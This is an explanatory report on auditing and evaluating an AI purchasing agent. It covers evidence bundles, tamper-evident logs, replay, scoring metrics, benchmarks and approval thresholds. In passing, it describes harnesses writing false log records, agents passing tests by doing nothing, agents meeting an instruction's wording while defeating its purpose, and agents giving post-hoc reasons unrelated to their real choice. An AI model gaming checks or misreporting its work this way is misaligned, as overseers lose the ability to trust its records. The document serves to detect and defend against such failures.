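Koch and Wellbrock propose a "minimum action-evidence bundle" of seven elements for any action with consequences outside the agent, such as sending an order. The table shows this bundle for the bearings, with invented names, times and numbers.

| Element | Question | Entry for the bearings order |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Who acted, and with what power? | Agent "buyer-01", for which the purchasing manager is responsible. It may draft any order and send orders up to EUR 1,000 |
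| Policy decision | Which rule applied, and with what result? | Approval rule, version 3: hold orders above EUR 1,000 for the manager |
| State before the action | What did the company's data show at that moment? | 16 February, 10:02: supplier approved, EUR 9,400 left in the maintenance budget, three quotes received |
| Proposed action | What exactly was the agent about to do? | Order 40 bearings at EUR 155 each, EUR 6,200 in total, from supplier 3071, for delivery by 9 March |
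| Outcome of the check | What happened to the proposal? | Held at 10:02. The manager approved it without changes at 10:41, from her own account |
| External reference | Where is the result in other systems? | Purchase order 48213 and the number of the supplier's confirmation email |
| Trace link | Where is the rest of the evidence? | Link to the quotes, the model's inputs and outputs, and every tool call |

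Each element connects the order to something an outsider can look up. The rule's version matters because the threshold may have changed since February, and the purchase order number lets the auditor compare the record with the supplier's copy. Koch and Wellbrock predict that companies with complete bundles will settle disputes more cheaply than companies that log only final results, but they ran no experiment to test this.

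Most of the bundle exists before the order leaves the company, but the purchase order number does not, so the manufacturer can write one entry before sending the order and another afterwards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, requires software to record a refusal or an escalation before the action could run, because a later entry cannot prove that the check came first. Two entries also help after a crash. If only the first exists, the order may or may not have gone out, so a buyer should check with the supplier before the agent sends it again.

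### An approval without a name

In one of Koch and Wellbrock's examples, the agent correctly pauses for approval and gets it, but the system stores only the approval. If the entry for the bearings was just "approved, 10:41", nobody could show that the purchase was sound, even if it was.

If the record doesn't identify the approver, the auditor cannot tell whether the approval came from the manager, a colleague with a lower approval limit, or the agent using someone else's login.

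The auditor needs the data the manager saw to know what she approved. If the supplier added EUR 250 for freight at 10:30, the manager may have agreed to EUR 6,200 or to EUR 6,450. If her screen showed only the winning quote, she couldn't have known that a cheaper one existed, and it would be unfair to blame her for ignoring it. The company should store the contents of the approval screen with her decision.

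Which system records the approval also matters. In a case that Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent emails a document to an outside address after somebody confirms the action in the agent's chat window. The mail system recorded the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval, so the only evidence of one comes from the agent's own software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops internet standards, likewise states in a draft on agents' permissions that a confirmation in the agent's interface is not authorisation by itself, and that the agent must tie it to a permission the server issued. The manufacturer's approval gate should therefore record the manager's decision, and the agent should be unable to write that entry.

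Automatic approvals need to be labelled as automatic. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) ran a prototype 150 times with a script that approved every request, and the audit trail recorded that a script had done so. Without that label, the approvals would appear to come from a manager. Even a complete record of what a manager was shown and clicked cannot establish whether she read it.

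### Suppliers that disappear before the order

The bundle covers only actions that change something, so it leaves out supplier triage. When the agent rejects a quote, no order goes out and no ledger changes. If the agent drops the best supplier by mistake, every later record can still be complete and correct.

Suppose a fourth firm had offered the bearings for EUR 5,800, with delivery on "03/04". The firm meant 4 March, before the 9 March deadline, but the agent read it as 3 April and rejected the quote as too late. The bundle for the EUR 6,200 order would not show this, and the fourth firm would never hear back.

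The company therefore needs a triage record with one row for every offer, including rejected ones. For the three actual quotes, it might contain the following.

| Quote | Place in the model's input | Facts extracted | Result | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 5,900 | 2 | 40 bearings, 5 March | Passed to a buyer for possible vetting | Supplier not on the approved list |
| EUR 6,200 | 1 | 40 bearings, 6 March | Selected | Lowest price from an approved supplier |
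| EUR 6,700 | 3 | 40 bearings, 27 February | Rejected | Price 8% higher, no credit for early delivery |

The record should include the version of the criteria in force and the original quotes, so that a person can compare the quotes with the extracted facts. It should also include each quote's place in the input, because models often favour an offer for its position. A reviewer could then see if the winning quote came first in nearly every purchase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises developers to log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on an agent's decisions.

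The agent cannot be the only source for this list, because any quote it overlooked would be missing. The company can check the list against the mail server's own record of incoming messages. If five replies to the request arrived and the triage record has four rows, one supplier has been left out. Open-ended web searches are harder to check, since no system lists the suppliers that a search missed. The company can at least store the search terms and the results, including firms that the agent never contacted.

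A losing supplier can then receive its own row without seeing its rivals' prices. The fourth firm would see "delivery 3 April, too late" and could point out the error the same day.

### Chained hashes and what they prove

An action record is worth little if somebody can quietly rewrite it. The usual protection is a hash, a short string that software computes from a text and that changes if the text does. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

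hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, n, content of entry n)

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, gives each log entry a sequence number, a hash of its contents and the hash of the previous entry. If somebody changes the price in entry 57 from EUR 6,200 to EUR 5,200, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If they also replace that hash, it no longer matches the one recorded in entry 58. Deleting an entry leaves a gap in the sequence numbers.

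A person with full control of the log can recompute every hash from entry 57 onwards, and the chain will verify again. To detect this, the company regularly sends the latest hash somewhere this person cannot alter it, such as storage that forbids overwriting or an outside timestamp service. If the manufacturer sends it at midnight, this person could still rewrite an afternoon entry undetected before then. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), ordinary agent-monitoring platforms lack this protection because they are designed on the assumption that whoever runs them is cooperative.

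These safeguards protect an entry only after it is written. If the entry was false from the start, the hash chain preserves the falsehood. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log and altered the harness so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

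The researchers found all 28 by checking the harness's log against a second log, and the second against the first. Separate software outside the harness's control had recorded the second log from the messages between the harness and the model. In a stricter test, the researchers set the comparison rules before the runs. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented entries in 84 unaltered records.

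Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second log when checking whether a record has been altered. In one test, twenty people read altered and unaltered records, with three people reading each one. A majority of the three readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. The best of three AI examiners flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones.

Logs also lose content without anybody tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs because it dropped replies that contained several tool calls. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Their experiments used short programming tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to purchasing. But purchasing logs have the same weakness, because a hash chain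 has no independent record to compare an entry with and so can't detect content that was missing when the entry was written.

An agent's log is easier to check in purchasing than in programming, because other records exist anyway. The mail server logs messages, the ordering system numbers its orders, and the supplier has its own copy. In Zhao's case, a correctly signed agent log listed three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The comparison reveals the fourth email but doesn't show who sent it, since a person may have used the account. *HANSARD* (2026), another design, numbers every event at the points an agent must pass through, so a missing event leaves a gap in the numbering. This works only on monitored channels, so an offer the agent accepts on a marketplace's own website would leave no gap.

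Zhao also proves that confirming compliance takes more evidence than refuting it. One order above EUR 1,000 with no approval in a complete approval log refutes the manufacturer's claim about February. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs an independent list of every order, because the agent's log would look the same if the agent had sent an order without logging it. If the company has lost the approval log for one afternoon, the auditor should judge that afternoon's orders "undecidable" and report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

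### Replaying a purchase

Ordinary software is the easiest part of a purchase to replay. The approval gate will return the same result if it is given the stored order, the version of the rule used then and a copy of the supplier register from 10:02 on 16 February. Today's register could give a different result, because the supplier may have lost its approval since.

An engineer can also replay the agent's run without calling the model, by feeding the model's stored outputs into the surrounding software and watching which tool receives which command. The replay has to use dummy tools, or it will repeat the original purchase.

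Calling the model again is less reliable, because language models normally choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same three quotes can lead to a different choice. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for tracing harm caused by groups of agents, has log fields for the model's hash and for the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. These fields can help a company reproduce a choice if it runs its own model on unchanged software. A company that rents a model over the internet often controls neither the model nor the seed, and the provider may have replaced the model since the agent made the purchase.

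Repeated runs can still show how stable the choice was. If the agent picks the EUR 6,200 quote in 19 of 20 reruns, the original decision was typical. If it does so in only 11, it was almost as likely to pick another quote, and a buyer should have made the decision. Neither result shows why the model picked that quote on 16 February.

### Can the agent's reasons serve as evidence?

An agent can easily write down its reasons, and companies have begun to store them. IMDA describes agents at the software company Workday that explain their recommendations in sensitive work, including the data they used, the main factors and any uncertainties. Such explanations can help engineers. When Google and Singapore's government tested an agent on applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application did not need. In its written reasoning, the agent treated some of these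 details as relevant or assumed that it had to pass on everything it received, which suggested that it needed more specific instructions.

The agent's stated reasons are much weaker evidence about a disputed purchase. The same model made the decision and wrote the explanation, and nobody else observed how it reached the decision. Suppose the agent picked the EUR 6,200 quote because it came first, then wrote that the quote offered the lowest price from an approved supplier. Even an accurate log would then contain a true statement about the quote instead of the reason the agent chose it.

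Liang and Xu's agents argued confidently even for contracts that lost money, but that experiment did not measure how often a stated reason differs from the real cause. Dai and colleagues measured how AI examiners treat an agent's own words by asking them to quote the evidence for their answers and mark which quotations rested on something other than the agent's statements. The three examiners overstated the share of such quotations by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. When one examiner was asked only what had happened in the 14 runs that contained an invented sentence, it repeated the sentence as the agent's report every time. A company that uses a second model to review its agent's explanations should expect the same weakness.

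Testing an agent's stated reason for a choice is better than only reading it. If the agent wrote that it chose a supplier because of delivery time, an engineer can give all the quotes the same delivery date and rerun the comparison several times. If the agent still chooses the same supplier, delivery time probably did not decide the original choice. The test shows how the model generally behaves, so it cannot establish what happened in the original run, but it can show that an explanation is unreliable.

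Booth and colleagues asked in February how agents could verifiably log both their actions and their intent. A mail server or an ordering system can confirm an action, but there is no second source for intent. The manufacturer should therefore store the agent's reasons under a label such as "agent's statement" and justify its choice of supplier with the facts and criteria in the triage record.

### Standards for agents' logs

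Several bodies are drafting logging standards, but none of the drafts is specific to purchasing. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard that had reached its final draft by September. It sets requirements for logging events in all kinds of AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards institute. A related European draft, EN 18229-1, covers how to identify the events worth logging, among other topics, according to the German engineering association VDE.

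The IETF draft on permissions, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), is more specific to agents, and an IETF working group has since adopted it. It requires tamper-evident logs that record at least the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time, any risk assessment and any withdrawal of access. As Zhao points out, this list leaves out the details that determine an action's effect. A log could record the action and decision as "create order: allowed" and meet the minimum without the supplier or the EUR 6,200 amount. The manufacturer would have to add both, along with the state before the action and the purchase order number.

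Other proposals overlap with this one. Sharif's format also records which software wrote each entry and the reason for any refusal. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for an agent's sessions and messages. IMDA suggests connecting agents to existing monitoring tools through standards such as OpenTelemetry, an open format for tracing the steps of a computer process. Until the drafts are final, a company can protect itself by storing the seven elements in a form it can export.

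### Confidential quotes, retention and cost

The IETF draft leaves the retention period to each company's policy. IMDA wants records of failed or problematic runs to be impossible to delete. Apart from any legal duties, the manufacturer has a practical reason to keep the audit trail for as long as someone could dispute the purchase. For bearings, that includes the warranty period.

Suppliers, however, do not want their prices to sit in a log for years. After the retention period, *aiAuthZ* erases the confidential content of an old entry but keeps the entry itself, with the decision and a hash of the content. An auditor can still verify the chain, because it never included the content directly. The auditor can also confirm that the agent rejected a quote on 16 February, but can no longer judge whether the rejection was justified.

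Hashing alone does not keep a price secret. Prices up to EUR 10,000 have only a million possible values in cents, so a laptop can hash them all in seconds and look for a match. The software should add a long random number to the price before hashing it, and erase that number together with the price.

Storage itself costs little. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per record. If each of the manufacturer's 10,000 yearly purchases produced fifty records of that size, the records would take up 32 gigabytes. The outside log in Dai and colleagues' tests took 2.78 times the space of the records it checked, which would add 89 gigabytes. Three scanned quotes per purchase, at two megabytes each, would add 60 gigabytes. The total for the year would be 181 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

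Reading the records is far more expensive. Checking 500,000 records at one minute each would occupy about five people full time. IMDA acknowledges that companies struggle to get anything useful from logs this large, and recommends concentrating on risky actions such as payments and database changes. Software can raise an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access or repeats a tool call too often, and people can read the full trail for those cases and a sample of the rest.

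## How should an agent's performance be reviewed?

An audit trail shows how the agent bought the forty bearings, but one good purchase may be luck. To judge the agent, the manufacturer has to define a good purchase in advance, then compare many of the agent's purchases with what would probably have happened without it.

### What to measure

The agent does several jobs and may do one well and another badly. For example, it could read every quote correctly and still reject the best supplier. The manufacturer therefore needs to measure its performance on each job separately.

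| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Price, freight, and the cost of late or faulty goods, compared with a stated baseline | A high baseline creates a saving on paper |
| Quote accuracy | Share of quotes with the correct price, quantity and delivery date in the agent's comparison | Easy quotes can hide errors in difficult ones |
| Delivery and quality | Share of orders that arrive complete, on time and without defects | Some defects appear only after months |
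| Policy breaches | Share of orders that broke a buying rule | An agent that buys nothing breaks no rules |
| Wrongly rejected suppliers | Share of rejected offers that a careful buyer would have pursued | Nobody notices these errors without checking rejections |
| Needless escalations | Share of escalated cases that the agent had the information and authority to decide | An agent can lower the figure by guessing |
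| Cost per order | Software, staff time and corrections, divided by the number of orders | Many reports leave out the time spent on checking |

Wrongly rejected offers are the hardest errors to count. Suppose the agent rejects 600 offers in a quarter. A buyer re-examines a random 100 of them, mixed with some accepted offers so the buyer can't tell which ones the agent rejected, and would have pursued four of the 100. This suggests the agent wrongly rejected about 24 of the 600, but with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 7 to 60.

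Cost per order rises considerably once it includes staff time and errors. If the software costs EUR 2 per order and a buyer who costs EUR 40 an hour spends three minutes checking each one, the total is EUR 4. If one order in fifty is wrong and costs EUR 150 to correct, errors add an average of EUR 3, bringing the total to EUR 7. A case study in IMDA's framework describes an agent that cut the work of answering a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but it doesn't report how long staff spent checking the answers.

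Speed alone is also a poor guide because, according to Gartner (2026), measures of output per unit of time miss new sources of value. In May, it advised chief procurement officers to move beyond them. That is reasonable, but a company still needs to know what a correct order costs before it can tell whether the agent is worth keeping.

### How the baseline changes a saving

A saving is the difference between what the company paid and what it would otherwise have paid. Nobody can observe the second amount, so the company has to choose a substitute. The manufacturer paid EUR 6,200 for forty bearings, which would have cost EUR 6,000 at the previous order's price of EUR 150 each. The inflation figure in the table is an assumption.

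| Baseline | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quote | EUR 6,700 | 7.5% saved |
| Last price paid, plus 5% inflation | EUR 6,300 | 1.6% saved |
| Average of the three quotes | EUR 6,267 | 1.1% saved |
| Last price paid | EUR 6,000 | 3.3% overspent |
| Lowest quote | EUR 5,900 | 5.1% overspent |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the highest quote is the weakest baseline because nobody proposed to pay it and the agent can raise it by inviting an expensive firm. The lowest quote is too strict a baseline here because it came from a supplier the manufacturer had not vetted. The last price paid, adjusted with a published price index, is harder to manipulate.

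Even that baseline can overstate the agent's savings. A human buyer would probably have chosen the same EUR 6,200 quote, in which case the agent saved nothing on the price. To measure what the agent adds, the manufacturer can randomly assign similar requests to the agent or a human buyer and compare the average total cost of the two groups.

Reviewers should also calculate savings from invoices instead of quotes. If the supplier adds EUR 250 for freight, the bearings cost EUR 6,450, and the 1.6% saving against the inflation-adjusted price becomes a 2.4% overspend.

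Procurement departments are under pressure to report good figures. In a survey of 160 senior procurement leaders by the consultancy ProcureAbility, 61% said their companies expected more savings than a year earlier (Veloso, 2026, *Procurement leaders face widening gap in resources*). It is therefore safer for the finance department to set the baseline before the trial starts.

### What companies report

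There is little field evidence on savings. A Gartner survey of 213 procurement executives found that AI delivers less value in purchasing costs than in other areas, but it relies on the executives' own judgement of value. According to Gibson, 36% of organisations with high "readiness" got high value from AI, compared with 13% of less prepared ones. Readiness means changes to roles and processes, and written policies and decision rules. Gartner attributes 65% of the difference in value to readiness.

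The survey does not prove that readiness causes value. Companies that get good results from AI may find it easier to justify redesigning their processes, and Gartner sells advice on such redesigns. The organisations that reported the most value also used broader measures, such as suppliers' experience and colleagues' satisfaction. These measures can capture real benefits, but a company that tracks more of them is more likely to find one that improved by chance.

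Surveys of AI use outside procurement have similar gaps. In August, Gartner (2026) reported that most chief supply chain officers were unclear about their returns from AI. In September, Gartner (2026) reported that about 11% of organisations did not know how much their function had spent on AI in 2025. They cannot calculate a cost per order without that figure. TechInformed notes that a Gartner release on returns from AI did not define how large a "positive return" had to be.

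The best-known field result predates today's language-model agents. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022), some of whose authors worked at Walmart, describes a 2021 pilot in which Walmart used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with smaller suppliers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and saved 1.5% on average. Walmart's buyers often had no time to negotiate these suppliers' standard terms, so the saving shows what Walmart gained by negotiating at all. It provides little evidence that software gets better terms than a buyer would.

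### Benchmarks with a known best answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. It avoids the baseline problem if its designers can calculate the best possible result. *Anchor*, published in May 2026, does this for ERP-Bench, a set of 300 procurement and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used program for managing orders, stock and production.

In a typical task, several customers need goods by certain dates. The agent can use existing stock, schedule production, or buy from suppliers with different prices, delivery times and minimum quantities. An optimization program, called a solver, calculates the best possible result in advance. When the agent finishes, another program checks the records in Odoo. It accepts any plan that follows all the rules and matches the solver's result, even if the agent chose different suppliers than the solver did.

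In 15,000 attempts, four models obeyed every rule 25.9% of the time and reached the best result 17.4% of the time. When they obeyed every rule, their plans averaged 93.4 out of 100 for closeness to the best result. The agents' main weakness was therefore breaking explicit rules, since they traded off costs fairly well when they followed the rules. This is encouraging for companies that use runtime checks, because software can test many such rules before an order goes out.

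The averages combine very different results. Agents that sent written commands to Odoo did better and cost less than agents that clicked through its screens. GPT-5.5 cost $5.28 per task with commands and $17.65 in a browser. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5.37 and $76.88, respectively. With commands, the agents solved 70.5% of the easy tasks and 22.3% of the hard ones at least once in five attempts. A company should give these success rates less weight, because it places a real order only once.

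Newer models have replaced both, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. ERP-Bench also leaves out negotiation and escalation, and its instructions are clearer than most requests at work. Its scoring method is still worth copying. An attempt that breaks any explicit rule gets no credit for a good result, and the manufacturer should likewise count a saving from an unapproved supplier as zero.

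#### Reading a buyer's request

*IndustryLLM* (2026), a September report from the Chinese company Alibaba, covers an earlier step, in which a model turns a buyer's message into precise catalogue fields. In one real request, a buyer asked for bolts, misspelled the steel grade, cited "16674", and gave the length first as 35 millimetres and then as 50. The model has to correct the grade, identify the number as a Chinese standard for flange bolts, and ask which length the buyer wants.

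Alibaba's researchers tested their model on 4,747 complex requests. Its output matched the reference answer exactly in 14.83% of cases, compared with 11.86% for a version without the extra industrial training. Also counting answers with the same meaning raised the model's score to 36.65%. On a separate multiple-choice test of 1,872 questions, it scored 82.91%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 15%, 37% or 83%, so a buyer should ask what the model had to produce and how the vendor scored it.

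Alibaba also ran randomised trials on its own marketplace, with about 100,000 users per group per day. In an 18-day trial, a new assistant built on the model replaced one built on Qwen3.5-Plus. The share of product attributes in standard form rose from 62.5% to 85.2%, and response time fell from 6–7 seconds to 1.5 seconds. The value of goods sold rose by 4.25%.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a month-to-month comparison. But the researchers changed the prompts and serving software along with the model, so the trial measures the combined effect of those changes. They also withheld the underlying sales figures. Most importantly for a buyer, higher sales on a marketplace are not evidence of savings, since customers may have found better parts or simply spent more.

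### From old orders to real ones

A good benchmark score does not show how the agent will handle the manufacturer's own catalogue, suppliers and rules. The manufacturer can test this in four steps, each slightly increasing the harm the agent could do.

1. **Offline tests.** The agent works through last year's requests in a copy of the purchasing system that cannot contact anyone.
2. **Running beside the buyers.** The agent receives each new request and drafts an order, but has no authority to send it. Human buyers make the actual purchase without seeing the draft.
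3. **Limited release.** The agent sends low-value orders for a few kinds of goods, such as gloves and toner, to approved suppliers.
4. **Continuing review.** The company checks a sample of orders every month for as long as it uses the agent.

For the offline tests, IMDA recommends checking whether the agent completes the task, follows procedures, seeks approval when it should, and uses the right tools in the right order. Testers should run each case several times, because the same request can produce different actions. They should also introduce errors deliberately, such as an expired approval or a supplier whose website is down. Last year's orders are useful test cases, but the buyers' decisions were not always correct.

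When the agent runs in parallel with the buyers, an experienced colleague can review the cases where their choices differ, without knowing which choice was the agent's. This step cannot test how well the agent negotiates, because suppliers never respond to its messages, or show whether its preferred supplier would have delivered on time.

The limited release fills these gaps and is the best time for the random comparison with human buyers. IMDA suggests restricting who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, did all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. It began with its own staff and less critical systems, and did not allow connections to outside tools. It used this phase to build central logging and fix network problems before extending the agents to other agencies. This method suits purchasing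 equally well.

### How many orders are enough?

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 orders, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is:

probability of no errors in 300 orders = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen orders and finds no errors, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, a sample with no errors would occur only about 5% of the time, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of orders checked gives the approximate upper limit (3 ÷ 300 = 1%). If the reviewer finds one error in the 300 orders, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

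For a company with 10,000 orders a year, a 1% error rate means 100 wrong orders. An agent that gets 98% of orders right has only a 36% chance of completing 50 independent orders without an error (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 40 orders a day, it would make at least one error on more than half of working days.

The agent would need an error rate of about 0.1% to have a 95% chance of completing 50 orders without a mistake. To establish that rate, the manufacturer would have to check nearly 3,000 orders and find no errors. For cheap goods, the check could cost more than the errors it prevents.

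These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is often untrue. If the agent misreads a glove supplier's new price list, it may get 200 orders wrong in one morning and none for the rest of the month. A sample from any other week would miss the problem. The reviewer should sample orders from different suppliers and months, count the errors and record the cause of each.

#### Rare and costly orders

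A purely random sample consists mostly of small orders. Suppose 100 of the manufacturer's 10,000 orders are above EUR 5,000, and the agent drafts ten of them wrongly. A random sample of 300 orders would include about three of the large ones and would have a 74% chance of missing all ten faulty ones.

It is better to check all 100 large orders and a random 200 of the 9,900 small ones. If the reviewer finds four errors among the large orders and two among the small ones, the two errors in 200 suggest about 99 errors among all the small orders. Adding the four large ones gives about 103 errors in 10,000 orders, or about 1%. Dividing the six errors found by the 300 orders checked would give 2%, which is too high because large orders are overrepresented in the sample and had a higher error rate.

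If a faulty small order loses EUR 20 and a faulty large one loses EUR 1,000, the 99 small errors cost EUR 1,980 in total and the four large ones cost EUR 4,000. The large orders then account for about two thirds of the loss, which a report that gave only the error rate would not show.

### Why a model update restarts the test

The 300 correct orders are evidence about the model that produced them. When the vendor replaces that model, the new one may make fewer errors overall but fail on different orders. An average score might not reveal a change like the one in Allouah and colleagues' experiment, where the favoured position shifted after the Gemini 2.5 Flash update.

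IMDA suggests that a model update or a change in autonomy may call for a full governance review, while small prompt changes can get a lighter one. Even a lighter review should include the offline tests, since they are easy to repeat and changing a few words in a prompt can alter an agent's choices.

When the test restarts, the manufacturer can keep using the old model to handle orders, if the vendor allows it, while the new one goes through the offline tests and runs beside it. The contract should require notice of updates and a period in which both versions remain available. If the vendor can change the model without notice, the company should run a small set of test purchases every day to detect a change in behaviour.

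### Gaming the measures

An agent can pass tests without doing the work. *Anchor* notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, an older set of simulated customer-service tasks, because the checking software accepted empty responses. To guard against this, ERP-Bench's designers ran a do-nothing agent through all 300 tasks and confirmed that it scored zero. They also entered the solver's own plan in each task and confirmed that it received full marks.

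The manufacturer can test its scorecard the same way. It could score a dummy program that rejects every offer and so never breaches policy, and another that escalates every decision and so never places a wrong order. If either gets a good overall rating, the scorecard is faulty.

ERP-Bench also flags any attempt that appears to beat the mathematically best plan, since that would indicate an error in the task or the checker. None of the 16,159 attempts did. In purchasing, a price 40% below normal deserves the same suspicion, because the agent may have ordered a cheaper part that doesn't fit.

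An agent can follow the wording of an instruction without serving its purpose. For example, an agent that must collect three quotes for bearings might invite two firms that do not sell them. The company should measure the agent's performance from invoices, delivery records and suppliers' messages, never from the agent's summary.

People can game a test too, sometimes without meaning to. An agent with a 2% error rate has a 13% chance of completing 100 orders without an error. If its project team runs five separate batches of 100 and reports only the best one, the chance that at least one batch has no errors is about 51%. The team should decide the number of orders in advance and report every batch.

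### Widening and narrowing the agent's authority

A review is of little use unless it leads to action. Yet Gibson reports that only 18% of the organisations in Gartner's survey of procurement executives had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve its actions. This was the lowest figure for any of the seven changes Gartner asked about.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a scheme for such decisions. An assessor rates the agent in twelve areas, including authority, policy enforcement, memory, tool safety and behaviour after a failure. The possible scores are 0 (no control), 1 (people check by hand), 2 (a written rule exists), 3 (software enforces the rule) and 4 (the company can also prove and replay the enforcement). An agent should score at least 3 in high-risk areas before it handles real work. The company then approves the agent, restricts it, fixes the problems,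 rejects it or continues to monitor it.

The scheme also has five levels of readiness. At the first, an agent works only in a test environment. At the second it may summarise information, at the third it may prepare actions for a person to approve, and at the fourth it may carry out limited actions alone. At the fifth it runs whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. The manufacturer's agent would be at the fourth level for orders up to EUR 1,000 and at the third for larger ones, so the level should be set separately for each type of purchase.

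In one of Sure's examples, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment that needs extra approval because it exceeds $50,000. The assessor checks that the software holds the payment, then adds the approval and checks that the same payment goes through. Testing both outcomes is sensible, since a system that blocked every payment would pass the first check. But the examples are only illustrations, and Sure reports no field test. Its scores mainly describe the controls around an agent. An agent could have excellent controls and still choose the first quote every time, so a company needs the purchasing measures as well.

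The manufacturer might write its own rules before the trial. The figures in the table are illustrative, and another company could choose stricter ones.

| Review result | Change in authority |
|---|---|
| No serious errors in 300 random orders, and deliveries as good as the buyers' | Raise the limit for that type of goods from EUR 1,000 to EUR 1,500 |
| Too many wrongly rejected suppliers | Have a buyer confirm every rejection, but leave the spending limit alone |
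| One order to an unapproved supplier | Let the agent only draft orders until engineers find the cause |
| New model | Return to offline tests, then run it beside the buyers |

The rules deliberately make the agent's authority easier to reduce than to increase. One serious breach reduces it at once, because the breach shows that a control failed, while an increase takes hundreds of correct orders. A higher limit also allows purchases that the earlier sample did not cover. Three hundred correct orders below EUR 1,000 provide little evidence about how the agent would handle an order for EUR 1,400, so it should first draft orders in the new range for buyers to check.

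The agent must not be able to change its own limits, however good its results. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, a specification written in advance sets the outer bounds on what the agents may do, and separate software keeps later permission changes within those bounds. The manufacturer's directors could set an outer bound of EUR 2,000 per order. The purchasing manager could then raise or lower the agent's limit within that bound after each review, but the directors would have to approve any limit above it.

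## Which purchases should a person approve?

The manufacturer's agent has the same EUR 1,000 approval threshold as a human buyer, and nobody has calculated whether that suits an agent. The manufacturer could set a better threshold by comparing the losses that approvals prevent with the cost of having a person review the purchases.

A company can also choose something between approving every order and approving none. IMDA's framework describes four levels of human involvement, shown here with examples from the manufacturer.

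| Level | When a person approves | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | A buyer approves each request for quotation, each reply to a supplier and each order |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, and the person can take over at any time | The agent collects and compares quotes alone, and a buyer approves every order |
| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps and failures only | The agent sends a EUR 400 order for gloves but stops at the EUR 6,200 order for bearings |
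| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions later | The agent sends every order, and a buyer examines a sample at the end of the month |

The manufacturer's present rule belongs to the "agent operates, human approves" level. A company can use different levels for different goods.

### Who wants more approval, and who wants less

The argument for having a person approve a wide range of purchases is that software can't check for some errors. A runtime check can confirm that a supplier is on the approved list, but GEP warns that agents may oversimplify trade-offs, give price the wrong weight relative to other factors, or miss the context. For example, a buyer may know that a bearing supplier is about to move its factory, even if that isn't in the quote. Approval just before the order goes out is also the last chance to stop a mistake cheaply.

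GEP wants people to handle complex trade-offs, ethical questions and exceptions. IBISWorld's *From Automation to Autonomy* (2026) likewise leaves supplier awards and high-value exceptions to procurement professionals. The strictest position comes from advertising, where agents buy ad space. Brinsa's *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Harden of the agency WPP Media said a person should be involved in every task. Brinsa asks whether the agencies' software enforces this, a fair question about any approval policy.

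Matt Yanchyshyn, who heads Amazon's marketplace for business software, argues for giving agents wide autonomy. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November, Amazon gave customers tools to set an agent's budget for certain products and decide which purchases need a person's approval. Yanchyshyn's example is an agent that is building a website and needs a sign-in service. "You shouldn't have to approve that," he told Fortune. The agent could start a free trial, or pay for a month, and have a working prototype to show. The product manager who asked for the website may not know which service to choose, so requiring their approval would add delay and catch few mistakes.

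The other argument for autonomy is the volume of deals. PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to reach binding terms in more supplier deals than their staff could handle. If a person had to approve each deal, much of the benefit would disappear.

Amazon gains when its customers buy faster, and Yanchyshyn chose an example that is cheap and easy to cancel. He also leaves the decision to each customer. Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, a compliance company that works with Amazon on the marketplace, expects agents to make small, frequent purchases alone but says people will always be involved in deals of seven figures or more. Apart from Harden's position, the disagreement is mostly about mid-sized orders, such as the one for bearings.

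### What a review is worth

A simple formula can help with these orders. Suppose the agent gets an order wrong with probability p, and a wrong order loses a share s of its value V. Without a review, the company should expect to lose p × s × V. A review costs c and catches a share d of the errors, which reduces the expected loss to p × (1 − d) × s × V. The review pays when the reduction is greater than its cost:

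p × d × s × V > c

The break-even order value is therefore:

V = c ÷ (p × d × s)

The inputs in the table are invented. The EUR 15 for a review would pay for about 22 minutes of a buyer's time at EUR 40 an hour.

| Case | p | d | s | c | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
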